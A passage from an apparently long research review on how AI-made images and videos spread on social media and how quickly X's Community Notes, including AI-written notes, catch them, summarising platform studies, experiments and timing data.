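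These results need not contradict the X datasets, because the comparison groups differ. Drolsbach and colleagues compared AI-made posts with other misleading posts that had attracted notes, while Livernoche and colleagues compared them with all other posts about the election. AI fakes can do better than other misleading posts but still do worse than posts in general. The Canadian comparison also did not adjust for follower numbers. Most accounts that posted many AI-made images were small, which may explain much of the difference in views.

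Other samples confirm that a few people post most of the material. According to *Synthetic Politics* (2025), about 12% of the images in discussions of the 2024 American election on X were AI-made, and 10% of the users who spread such images accounted for 80% of them. The researchers identified the images with an AI model, GPT-4o, rather than relying on notes.

Averages can hide the few fakes that reach millions. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes one from January 2026, when US security forces shot a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. A retired American general posted an AI-altered image of the shooting, and the post drew more than nine million views. The shooting itself was already enraging, which probably helped the altered image spread. An audience that large also depends a good deal on the prominence of the account.

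### Cascades on Reddit

In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) grouped 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities, including r/conspiracy and r/politics, into 1,804 cascades of posts that shared an image. They used one classifier to label titles as misinformation and another to label images as AI-made. Cascades with both labels contained 27 posts on average, compared with 5.1 for those labelled only as AI-made, 2.6 for those labelled only as misinformation, and 2.3 for those with neither label.

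Images labelled both AI-made and false seem to spread about ten times as far as those labelled only false, but the timing does not look like the rapid spread that the outrage view describes. In these cascades, the first repost came 58 days after the original on average, and the cascade lasted about 19 months, so fact-checkers would have had ample time. People seem to have kept posting the same picture, nearly always within one community.

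The labels are also uncertain. The misinformation classifier agreed with human judgement on about 80% of the titles. If one suspicious title is enough to label a cascade, large cascades will be labelled more often simply because they contain more titles. The posts were about three and a half years old on average, so many probably date from before image generators were widely available. Some of the "AI-made" images may therefore be edited photographs or classifier errors.

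Chauhan and colleagues also report the depth of each cascade, but this adds no information beyond the number of posts. Reddit doesn't always record where a reposter found an image, so they linked each post without a recorded source to the one before it in time. This turns nearly every cascade into a single chain, and the average depth is exactly one less than the average number of posts.

Individual posts show a different pattern. Posts labelled as both misinformation and AI images averaged about 23,000 points, compared with about 35,600 for misinformation without AI images and 1,800 for AI images without misinformation. On this measure, false titles attracted votes and AI-made pictures did not add to them. The study measured positive and negative wording in general, but not outrage.

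### Experiments with negative pictures

Platform data cannot show whether the emotion in a fabricated picture causes people to share it. *Domain-specific emotional effects of deepfakes on news-sharing behaviour* reports two online experiments, with 487 and 479 participants, that tested how this emotion affects willingness to share. The researchers used GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion to vary how negative a picture was while keeping the news context the same. Negative pictures made people more willing to share political news but made no difference for entertainment news. Replacing a negative picture with a milder one lowered willingness to share political news, even among people who had been inclined to share it.

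Since the story stayed the same, the importance of the event cannot explain the difference. This result fills a gap in the research on moral contagion, which mostly counted words. It may also help reconcile the platform results. Negativity may help spread the 39% of AI-made misleading posts that are about politics, while the many jokes and celebrity pictures spread for other reasons.

The result for entertainment is less certain. *Survey Experiment on News Sharing Behavior Generated by AI* (2024), a conference abstract with otherwise similar findings, reports that milder pictures could make people less willing to share on both subjects. Neither work isolates outrage, since a picture can be negative because it is sad or frightening. The experiments relied on what participants said they would share. They also tested only AI-made pictures, so they can't show whether a real photograph with a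 false caption would have worked just as well.

Sharma provides the closest support for the outrage view, using a marketing theory about consumers who hate a brand. People who hated a political party were more willing to share political deepfakes, partly because they were less willing to check them first. The link was stronger among people with high moral consciousness, which fits the idea that sharers believe they are taking a moral stand. Sharma interprets the sharing as revenge on the party. However, hatred of a party is a lasting attitude rather than a reaction to a particular wrong, as outrage is, and someone who hates a party may share any attack on it, whether or not the attack is enraging.

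Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. But the effect of deepfakes on willingness to share varied with media literacy, so stronger emotions need not lead to the same amount of sharing in everyone.

### Sharing out of misplaced certainty

People may also share AI-made videos calmly, because they are sure that the videos are real. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them AI-made. Participants said whether each video was AI-made, how certain they were, and how likely they were to share it with family or friends. They were right 62.5% of the time. The least accurate quarter of participants were right 45% of the time but felt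 62% certain on average.

The researchers calculated excess certainty by taking a person's stated certainty and subtracting one if the answer was correct or zero if it was wrong. Someone who was 80% certain had an excess certainty of 0.8 if wrong and −0.2 if right. The researchers averaged these values over the 18 videos. People whose excess certainty was one standard deviation higher rated their willingness to share 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale, where the average answer was 2.44. Two other forms of overconfidence, expecting too many correct answers and overrating oneself compared with others, had no clear link with sharing when the researchers analyzed all three together.

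Overconfidence was associated with more willingness to share videos that participants thought were human-made, and less willingness to share those they thought were AI-made. This fits the information view, since people who wrongly believe a video is real might not share it if they learned otherwise.

The study is correlational, and asking about AI before every sharing decision may have made participants think about it more than they would in a feed. It also provides little evidence about enraging fakes, since the videos showed ordinary scenes, such as cooking, that give people no reason for outrage. But it does show that people can be willing to share an AI-made video without being outraged by it.

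### Paid fakes in the Hungarian campaign

Campaigners can also pay to reach an audience. In *Synthetic Influence*, Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) examined AI-made videos in Hungary's election campaign. Fidesz, the governing party at the time, and its allied groups used them most. One realistic video showed a girl waiting for her father, whom soldiers capture and execute. Its message was that the opposition party TISZA would drag Hungary into war. Others portrayed TISZA's leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of the European Commission's president or as a psychiatric patient in a straitjacket.

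The most popular video, a cartoon, had 28 million plays in a country with 8.1 million registered voters. A video of a "TISZA Santa Claus" bringing harmful gifts had 17 million. Demény and colleagues attribute much of this reach to advertising. Each of the cartoon's six advertisements reached between 600,000 and a million users, even though Facebook had formally banned political advertising. Two anonymous pages that posted war videos had too few followers to reach many people without paying.

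Advertisements don't need anyone to repost them, so this case is little evidence of whether outrage spreads fakes. But it shows that AI-made political videos can reach many people without a cascade of reposts, and that campaigners chose fear and ridicule at least as often as anger. The videos closest to outrage came from a news outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, an opposition party. In six realistic clips, Hungarians living abroad said they would vote for Viktor Orbán or Fidesz, then laughed mockingly. Demény and colleagues think these could stir resentment among opposition voters at home. Each clip had between 141,000 and 330,000 plays.

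A survey of 1,000 Hungarians in March 2026 found that 73% had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-made. Of these, 52% had sometimes been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had believed one that later proved fake. The survey measured exposure and deception, but not anger or sharing. Some people wrongly suspect genuine videos, so 73% may not be the exact share who saw AI-made ones.

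The same paper describes a Slovak case that fits the outrage view better. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording appeared in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. Users shared it thousands of times on Facebook and TikTok during the legal pre-election silence, when parties and media could not easily respond. Like the Pikesville clip, it was an audio recording that implicated named people in serious wrongdoing. Neither of the large X datasets separates out such recordings, so researchers cannot use the datasets to tell whether the two cases are typical.

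### What would settle the question

A decisive study would begin with a random sample of everything people see on a platform, rather than posts that volunteers have flagged. For each post, researchers would need to know how it was made, how much outrage it provoked, and how many people saw and reposted it. They would have to establish AI origin by several methods, including human checks, because detection software increasingly misses recent images. They would also have to measure outrage in readers' reactions and, extending what Park and colleagues did with YouTube thumbnails, in pictures and sound as well as captions.

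They could then add the term that Drolsbach and colleagues left out:

ln(expected reposts) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × outrage + *d* × (AI × outrage) + controls

Here AI is 1 for an AI-made post and 0 for any other, and outrage is 1 for an enraging post and 0 for a mild one. If *c* is 0.2 and *d* is zero, outrage raises reposts by 22% whether or not a post is AI-made. If *d* is 0.1, outrage raises the reposts of AI-made posts by 35% and of others by 22%. Even if *d* is zero, AI-made posts as a group could gain more reposts from outrage if more of them are enraging, so the researchers would also have to compare the share of enraging posts in each group.

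Even this would not account for important events, which attract fakes, anger and reposts all at once. An experiment could remove this problem by randomly showing people one of four versions of the same accusation: an AI-made clip or real footage with a false caption, each in an enraging or a mild form. Participants would need a feed where they could actually share posts with one another, and researchers would ask whether they believed what they saw. If the enraging versions spread further than the mild ones, but the AI-made clip spread no further than the footage, the result would show that outrage increases sharing and AI does not. If the AI-made clip spread further than the footage only in its enraging form, this would support the view that AI-made media spreads through outrage, which now lacks such evidence.

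Researchers could not ethically release an enraging fake about a real person on a public platform, so they would have to use invented people in a closed network and tell participants the truth afterwards. Such an experiment could underestimate the effect, because participants might feel less outrage about a stranger than Baltimore residents felt about a local principal.

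## How late checks arrive and how much spread they miss

When a misleading post on X gets a Community Note, the note typically appears 14 to 23 hours after the post, depending on the study. By then the post has received two thirds to three quarters of the reposts it would have received without a note. The note roughly halves the remaining reposts, so it prevents only about 12% to 16% of the total. These estimates cover all kinds of misleading posts from 2022 to 2024, with no separate estimate for AI-made posts.

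### How a note gets from proposal to display

Anyone who has used X for six months and has a verified phone number can become a contributor, as Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, explain. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. A note then goes through four steps:

1. A contributor marks a post as misleading and writes a short explanation, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors can see it, but ordinary users cannot.
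2. The note has the status "Needs More Ratings" until at least five contributors have rated it.
3. X's algorithm calculates a helpfulness score from the ratings. If the score reaches 0.40, the note appears under the post for everyone.
4. The score can still rise or fall as more ratings come in. After two weeks X locks the note's status.

The score is not a count of votes. In simplified form, X's published algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

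rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *p* × *q*

Here *m* is the average rating across all notes, *g* is how generous this rater usually is, and *h* is the note's helpfulness score. The last term covers viewpoint, where *p* and *q* are the positions of the rater and the note on the same scale. The algorithm infers these positions from contributors' past ratings, and X does not ask about anyone's politics.

Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the average rating is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous, with half at position 1 and half at position −1. If everyone on one side rates a note helpful and everyone on the other rates it unhelpful, viewpoint explains all the ratings and *h* is zero, however many people vote. If everyone on one side and 80% of the other side rate it helpful, *h* is 0.4 and the note just qualifies.

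A note on a partisan post can collect plenty of approval from one side within minutes, but it does not appear until enough people from the other side have seen it and agreed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5% reached agreement on publication. On 69% of the posts they compared, note writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings came in. Some of these removals may have corrected bad notes, but a post author's followers can also cause them. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, describes an influencer who had called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event". The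 influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down the note on the post. Many users rated the note unhelpful within an hour, and it disappeared.

### Writing time and rating time

Before a note appears, somebody has to write it and then enough people have to rate it. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both delays for English-language notes on health posts up to October 2025.

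| Type of health post | Median hours from post to first note | Median hours from note to verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Text and image | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Text and video | 6.1 | 6.4 |

Writing a note takes about as long as rating it. Even if people or AI note writers produced every note the moment a post went up, readers would still wait six or seven hours for the ratings. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, expect rating to become the main bottleneck as AI drafts more of the notes.

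Fu and colleagues could time only the 13% of their 48,295 notes that received a verdict, because raters never agreed on the rest. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which also studied health notes, found a similar rating time of 7.2 hours but a longer writing time of 10.4 hours. The difference may come from which notes the researchers counted. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes written late are less likely to reach agreement, so a sample of notes with verdicts will contain more early ones.

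A few very slow notes make the average wait much longer than the typical one. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a mean time of 65.7 hours from post to displayed note, whereas the medians in other studies lie between 14 and 23 hours.

### What a note does to a post

To measure the effect of a note, researchers need to know how the post would have spread without it. They can't simply compare posts with and without notes, because notes tend to appear on more popular posts. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) used the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for each post with a note out of other posts.

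Researchers tracked 40,078 posts with notes proposed between 16 March and 23 June 2023, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. A note appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a weighted average of several of the other 33,321 posts, choosing the weights so that the average matched the post's growth until the note appeared. They then compared the two over the next 48 hours.

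Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears, and a mixture of 60% post A and 40% post B matches its repost history. Over the next two days A gains 500 reposts and B gains 250, so the mixture gains 400. If the real post gains only 200, the researchers estimate that the note halved the post's further reposts.

On average, notes reduced later reposts by 46.1%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour, as expected. A weakness of the method is that the comparison posts were ones whose proposed notes never won agreement, perhaps because their claims were more debatable. But results changed little when the researchers used only comparison posts whose notes had come close to qualifying.

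Over the whole life of a post, including the time before the note, the reduction in reposts was only 11.6%.

### How many reposts were still to come

The two percentages together show how late the notes were. As explained earlier, a check prevents *r*(1 − *S*) of all sharing, where *r* is its effect on later sharing and *S* the fraction already over. The share still to come is therefore:

1 − *S* = (reduction over the post's life) / (reduction after the note)

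For reposts this is 11.6 / 46.1, or about 25%. The absolute numbers give the same result. The average post had 1,975 reposts and would have had 2,234 without a note, so the note prevented 259. If 259 is 46.1% of the reposts still to come, there were about 562 of those. Even a note that stopped all further reposting would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the 2,234.

Slaughter and colleagues also split the posts into four equal groups by how quickly the note appeared. The last column below applies the same division to each group.

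| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts over the post's life | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | about 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | about 28% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | about 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

Notes in the fastest group prevented nearly six times as large a share of reposts as those that took 23 to 47 hours. Most of this gap arose because the share of reposts still to come was about 4.5 times as large when the fastest notes appeared. Those notes were only about 1.3 times as effective at reducing the remaining reposts. Slaughter and colleagues warn that the groups may differ in other ways, since raters may agree sooner on blatant falsehoods, which users might also be more willing to stop sharing.

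Other engagement was less complete when the notes appeared. Notes reduced later views by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, so about 41% of views were still to come. A late note can therefore inform many readers even if it prevents few reposts. It can also attract readers. On posts more than 47 hours old, a note was followed by 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than expected without it, although likes and reposts still fell.

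### Why a half-life is a poor guide

The usual argument that checks come too late relies on a post's half-life, the time it takes to get half of its reposts. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) followed 237,180 posts with proposed notes for 36 hours each. The average half-life was 6.25 hours for posts with a displayed note and 5.75 hours for the others. Only 13.5% of displayed notes appeared within 5.75 hours, and the median delay was 18.1 hours.

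After 18.1 hours, about a quarter of reposts and two fifths of views were still to come. If the remaining reposts had halved every 6.25 hours, only about 13% would have remained by then, and 8% after 23 hours, the median delay in the data of Slaughter and colleagues. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* cites an even shorter half-life of 79.5 minutes for the views of a tweet, which would have left less than a hundredth of 1% after 18.1 hours.

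The mismatch arises partly because sharing does not fade at a constant rate. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) found that tweets received half of their retweets in the first 5 hours and 80% within 16 hours. With a constant half-life of 5 hours, they would have received 89% by then. Some posts also reach a new audience a day later, when a larger account shares them.

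Posts with notes also tend to spread more widely than others. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, reports a median of 432 reposts in 36 hours for posts with a displayed note, compared with 258 for the rest. A post has to stay in circulation long enough for enough raters to see it, so posts that stop circulating quickly are less likely to get a note. Renault and colleagues found that notes appear sooner on highly visible tweets. The average from Slaughter and colleagues is based on total reposts, so it gives these widely shared posts more weight.

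A half-life helps in judging how urgently a typical post needs a check, but it is a poor guide to how much a note can achieve on the posts that get one.

### Why the roll-out seemed to do nothing

Three teams have estimated the effect of a note once it appears, and their results are fairly close.

| | Posts from | Median delay | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
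| Slaughter and colleagues | March to June 2023 | about 23 hours | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | 14.3 hours | 49.1% | 16.3% |
| Chuai and colleagues (2026) | October 2022 to June 2024 | 18.1 hours | 61.2% | 14.9% |

Renault and colleagues compared tweets whose notes had scored just above the 0.40 threshold with tweets whose notes had scored just below it. Notes with nearly equal scores should be of similar quality, so the main difference is that only the first group's notes were visible. The comparison is fair, but it used only 575 tweets with visible notes and 711 without.

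Chuai and colleagues matched each noted post with a similar post that had no displayed note, and compared how reposting changed on both. For example, if hourly reposts fell from 100 to 20 on noted posts and from 100 to 50 on the matched ones, the note would have reduced reposts by 60%, from 50 to 20. The measured reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour after the note to 67.4% in the twelfth. X's ranking algorithm does not demote noted posts, so the researchers attribute the effect to users' decisions.

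Chuai and colleagues' higher figure of 61.2% may partly reflect the longer period they covered, since notes became more effective over time. Their estimates for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied range from 45.6% to 55.2%. Their overall reduction of 14.9% gives every post equal weight. When all reposts are added up instead, the average falls from 2,222 to 1,792, or 19%, because notes prevented a larger share of reposts on popular posts.

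An earlier study, which shares some authors with Chuai and colleagues' paper, found no detectable effect. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* compared tweets posted before and after X made notes visible to all users, first in the United States in October 2022 and then worldwide that December. The researchers had only each tweet's final retweet and like counts, so they couldn't see whether sharing slowed after a note appeared.

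The early notes were also weak. In their 2024 version, Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced later reposts by only about 25% in each of the first two months. If a quarter of reposts came after the note appeared, notes would have reduced the total by about 6%. Final retweet counts vary so widely between tweets that a study could easily miss such a small change. The results are therefore compatible, with notes having little effect on the total at first and a larger but still modest effect later.

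Chuai and colleagues simulated showing every note two hours after the post, and total reposts fell by 52.3%. In simulations where notes appeared more than 24 hours after the post, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. The simulation assumes that a note shown after two hours would be as accurate and convincing as one that raters had discussed for a day.

These totals leave out the reposts prevented when authors delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of an author deleting a misleading post were 94.3% higher if a note appeared on it. Renault and colleagues found that authors had deleted 15.8% of tweets with notes just above the threshold and 8.6% of those just below it. Deletion stops a post from spreading any further, but X does not reveal when it happened, so nobody can work out how many reposts it prevented. Many authors may delete a post only after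 most of its audience has seen it.

### Who stops sharing

Notes reduce reposting more among strangers than among an author's regular audience. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts with and without notes that gained similar numbers of reposts after the note appeared, or would have appeared. Cascades with notes were shallower but no less broad, so notes mainly shortened the chains of people reposting from one another. Chuai and colleagues found the same pattern among individual users, with notes reducing reposts by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among people who had.

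Notes can do less when a large account posts an enraging clip to loyal followers, most of whom repost it directly. Much of the spread happens before a note appears, and these followers respond least to notes. Chuai and colleagues also found that notes had weaker effects on posts from accounts with many followers and on political posts.

Notes may work better than average on doctored pictures and videos. Slaughter and colleagues found that, after a note was attached, posts with a single image got 50.7% fewer new reposts, posts with a video 45.6% fewer and text-only posts 37.9% fewer. Notes flagging altered media were among those with the largest effects. Chuai and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting a smaller effect for posts with media in their results and a larger one in their discussion.

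### How quickly notes reach AI-made media

In the CONVEX dataset, which runs to January 2026, AI-made posts took longer to receive their first proposed note than miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues included proposed notes whether or not raters later approved them.

| | Median hours to first note | Posts whose notes reached a verdict | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos | 11.3 | 36.2% | 81.4% |
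| Miscaptioned videos | 9.1 | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| AI-made images | 11.7 | 30.5% | 69.4% |
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 | 28.4% | 66.8% |

Once someone has written a note, raters agree more often about AI-made videos than about miscaptioned ones. Multiplying the two percentages for videos suggests, very roughly, that 29 of every 100 noted AI-made videos get a helpful note, compared with 21 of every 100 miscaptioned ones. For images, the difference is small. Chrysidis and colleagues think AI-made media often contains visible errors that people of any political view can recognise, and that note writers can cite AI tools as evidence.

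The delay before the first note matters more for how far the post spreads. The extra two hours come while the post is still gaining reposts quickly, and the time raters need adds to the delay. Chrysidis and colleagues do not report how long raters took, so quick agreement might make up for some of the late start. AI-made videos needed fewer notes before one reached a verdict (1.26 on average, compared with 1.41 for miscaptioned videos), which may mean that raters agreed sooner, but the number of notes measures effort rather than time.

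High agreement may also depend on what the videos are about. Many AI-made posts are jokes or celebrity pictures, and people who disagree about politics can easily agree that these are fake. A fabricated clip that makes one party look monstrous is likely to divide raters more. Chrysidis and colleagues did not separate enraging videos from harmless ones, so they can't show whether enraging fakes take longer to be checked.

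### Crises and divisive subjects

Evidence from breaking news is thinner and less encouraging. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the United States in autumn 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about the storms, which had more than 111 million views in total. Only 10% had a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours to appear, a figure given as an average in the report's summary and a median in its main text. On half of the remaining posts, contributors had proposed notes that never got enough helpful ratings.

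They found a similar pattern after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity received a note. Both samples are small, and the 46-hour figure is based on about five posts. But that delay is about three times the median of 15.6 hours that they found for noted posts in general between March 2024 and March 2025.

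In a crisis, facts are scarce and many new claims appear at once, so contributors have less to cite and more to check. A post about a hurricane may also lose its audience within a day or two, once the storm has passed. If a note appears 46 hours after the post, about a tenth of the reposts, and perhaps fewer, are still to come, based on the time bands used by Slaughter and colleagues.

Political division also slows notes by making it harder for raters to agree. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 most-rated proposed notes about the 2024 American election. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had displayed only two. The other nine had plenty of ratings but not enough agreement, and more time would not necessarily have produced it.

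Notes miss all the sharing of posts on which they never appear. The effects that Slaughter, Chuai, Renault and their colleagues measured apply only to the minority of posts on which a note appeared, so the reduction across all misleading posts must be smaller than 12% to 16%.

### The speed of professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers are usually slower than the crowd. Chuai and colleagues write that a thorough investigation often takes many hours or days. Fact-checkers can publish without waiting for political opponents to agree, but they are few, and most of their verdicts appear on their own websites. A 2017 survey found that more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking site.

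The verdicts reach more people when a platform attaches them to posts. Chuai and colleagues cite internal figures from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which suggest that labels on false election posts reduced their total sharing by about 8%. Meta also claimed that labelling false posts and showing them to fewer people reduced later sharing by about 80%. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio would not show how late the labels were, but they resemble the pattern for notes, with a large effect on later sharing and a small one on the total.

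Crowd-written notes also depend on professional fact-checkers. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of notes link to a fact-checking source. A note that relies on a published fact-check cannot appear before it. In the Pikesville case, police did not announce that the recording was fake until more than three months after it spread. A note written in the first few days could have cited only Eiswert's denial and a union leader's opinion, which many readers dismissed.

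### Claims that come back

A check can arrive in time if someone has already written it for an earlier post. X now shows a note about a picture or video on other posts with matching media, so copies of a known fake can carry the note from the start. Slaughter and colleagues collected their data before this change and expect it to reduce engagement further.

Arora and colleagues tested how often helpful notes on X could also be used for written claims on Bluesky, a smaller rival. They took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in the last week of May 2026 and found 140 of them on Bluesky, in 916 matching posts. For 47.8% of those posts, a helpful note already existed on X when the post appeared. For the rest, the median wait for a note was about half a day.

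The researchers left out notes that were mainly about pictures or videos, so the 47.8% does not apply to AI-made media. Reusing notes should help most with old photographs and rumours that keep coming back. A newly fabricated clip has no earlier note to reuse, so the first posts of it will spread unchecked until somebody writes a note and the raters agree on it.

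## Whether AI can make verification fast enough

AI has increased the number of Community Notes and often writes the first one on a post, but nobody has shown that notes now reach readers much sooner. Human raters still decide which notes X displays, and they take hours. Chatbots answer within a minute or so, but few people other than the person who asked see the answer. In a test on images from X, AI models and detection software recognised fewer AI-made pictures as image generators improved.

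### How an AI note writer works

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how the system works. They work for Community Notes and run both the system and its most productive AI writer, the Community Writer, so they are assessing their own product. A note from the Community Writer goes through five stages:

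1. X supplies posts that users doubt. Users can request a note, or show doubt in other ways, such as asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true.
2. The Community Writer predicts which posts could earn a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X, and each drafts up to three notes or declines to write one.
3. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to win over raters, repeat recent mistakes or cite sources that don't support them. If a draft says that a picture is taken out of context, the source has to show the same picture.
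4. The Community Writer submits the surviving notes, up to a daily quota.
5. Human contributors rate them, and X's algorithm scores them exactly as it scores notes by people. The Community Writer checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The third stage suits miscaptioned media better than AI-made media, which may have no original to show.

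The quota depends on a writer's hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters find unhelpful. If X displays 15 of a writer's 100 notes and raters find 5 unhelpful, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it may submit 500. This stops AI writers from flooding the raters with poor notes.

X sorts the doubted posts into four feeds. A post enters the largest feed when there are only weak signs of doubt, and moves into smaller feeds as more users question it.

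| Feed (June 2026) | Posts per day | Median age of a post on arrival | Posts on which the Community Writer earned a displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 206 |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 988 |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 1,361 |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 946 |

An AI writer that uses only the smallest feed gets posts that many users doubt, but the typical post is already ten hours old. The largest feed supplies posts about seven hours sooner, but many of them need no note. Only about a quarter of the Community Writer's successes came from that feed. Successful posts may have arrived sooner than the typical post in their feed, but the ages suggest that AI writers often start hours late, however fast they write.

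### What the Community Notes team measured

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all notes proposed on X and 52% of those displayed. Its notes received 55% of all views of displayed notes but used only 22% of the ratings. Other writers' notes therefore needed nearly four times as many ratings for each note displayed as the Community Writer's did.

Miller and colleagues also report that the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and they credit AI writers with part of the increase. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note from a human writer, which they take as a sign that AI extends the system's coverage. Some of these posts might have received a human note anyway, since contributors may not bother to write one when a good AI note is already there. Another 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI note,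 so people still cover many posts that AI writers miss.

The evidence on speed is narrower. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. It was ahead of other AI writers 95% of the time. Miller and colleagues write that being first leads to earlier display, but they do not report how long the notes took to appear or how long readers waited before AI writers arrived. A first note could be five minutes or five hours ahead, and it still has to wait for ratings.

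### A field test by outside researchers

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer published between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but have also published research with members of X's team.

Raters liked the AI notes better than human notes. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political views, especially on the right. Raters more often said that the AI notes cited good sources, and less often that they were argumentative.

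Yet X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing. X gave their AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes had more time to gather ratings and received a median of 51, compared with 22 for the AI notes.

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker also looked at AI and human notes that contributors had submitted at nearly the same time.

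| Notes compared | Displayed notes (AI, human) | Median hours to display, AI | Median hours to display, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 211, 240 | 7.38 | 5.90 |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 22, 24 | 6.01 | 5.67 |
| Within 60 minutes | 41, 49 | 4.61 | 5.55 |
| Within 90 minutes | 50, 63 | 4.96 | 5.46 |

Human notes appeared sooner in the full sample and the 30-minute sample, and AI notes appeared sooner in the other two. None of the differences is statistically significant, though the one in the full sample comes close, and the matched samples are small. There is no reason here to think that raters approve AI notes faster than human ones. Even when both kinds started at about the same time, the typical successful note took between four and a half and six hours to appear.

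If a note appeared five hours after its post, about half the reposts would still be to come, compared with a quarter now. AI writers could be that fast only if they received posts almost as soon as users published them, which they don't yet.

Raters with criticisms were also more likely to call a note unnecessary when the AI wrote it (37%) than when a human did (26%). The AI writer often took jokes, satire or opinions literally. This matters for AI-made media, much of which is humorous, because notes on obvious jokes use up ratings needed for notes on deceptive fakes.

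### The shortage of ratings

Rating is now the bottleneck, as Arora and colleagues expected. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can display it. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten, so those notes could not have appeared however good they were.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that AI notes had a median of 12 raters, compared with 23 for human notes, over about three months to May 2026. The median was only 5 for collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts these notes, contributors rate them and suggest changes, and Grok may include those changes in a new version.

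Collaborative notes improved as Grok revised them, and contributors' factual challenges helped most. But X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes, and the collaborative notes that reached a verdict took longer to do so. Only 41% of the people who rated a note's first version came back to rate the second, so a better version often starts with fewer ratings than the one it replaces.

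De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next and notifying earlier raters. They found that 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note. These posts may have been harder to check, which could partly explain the low success rate.

In about 5% of suggestions on collaborative notes, raters objected to using AI in Community Notes at all. More AI notes could therefore make the shortage worse if they discourage the volunteers the system depends on.

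### Displaying notes by precedent

X could also display notes on fewer ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that X's algorithm in effect starts every note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. For a note with *k* real ratings, the score is approximately:

score = average helpfulness × *k* / (*k* + 9)

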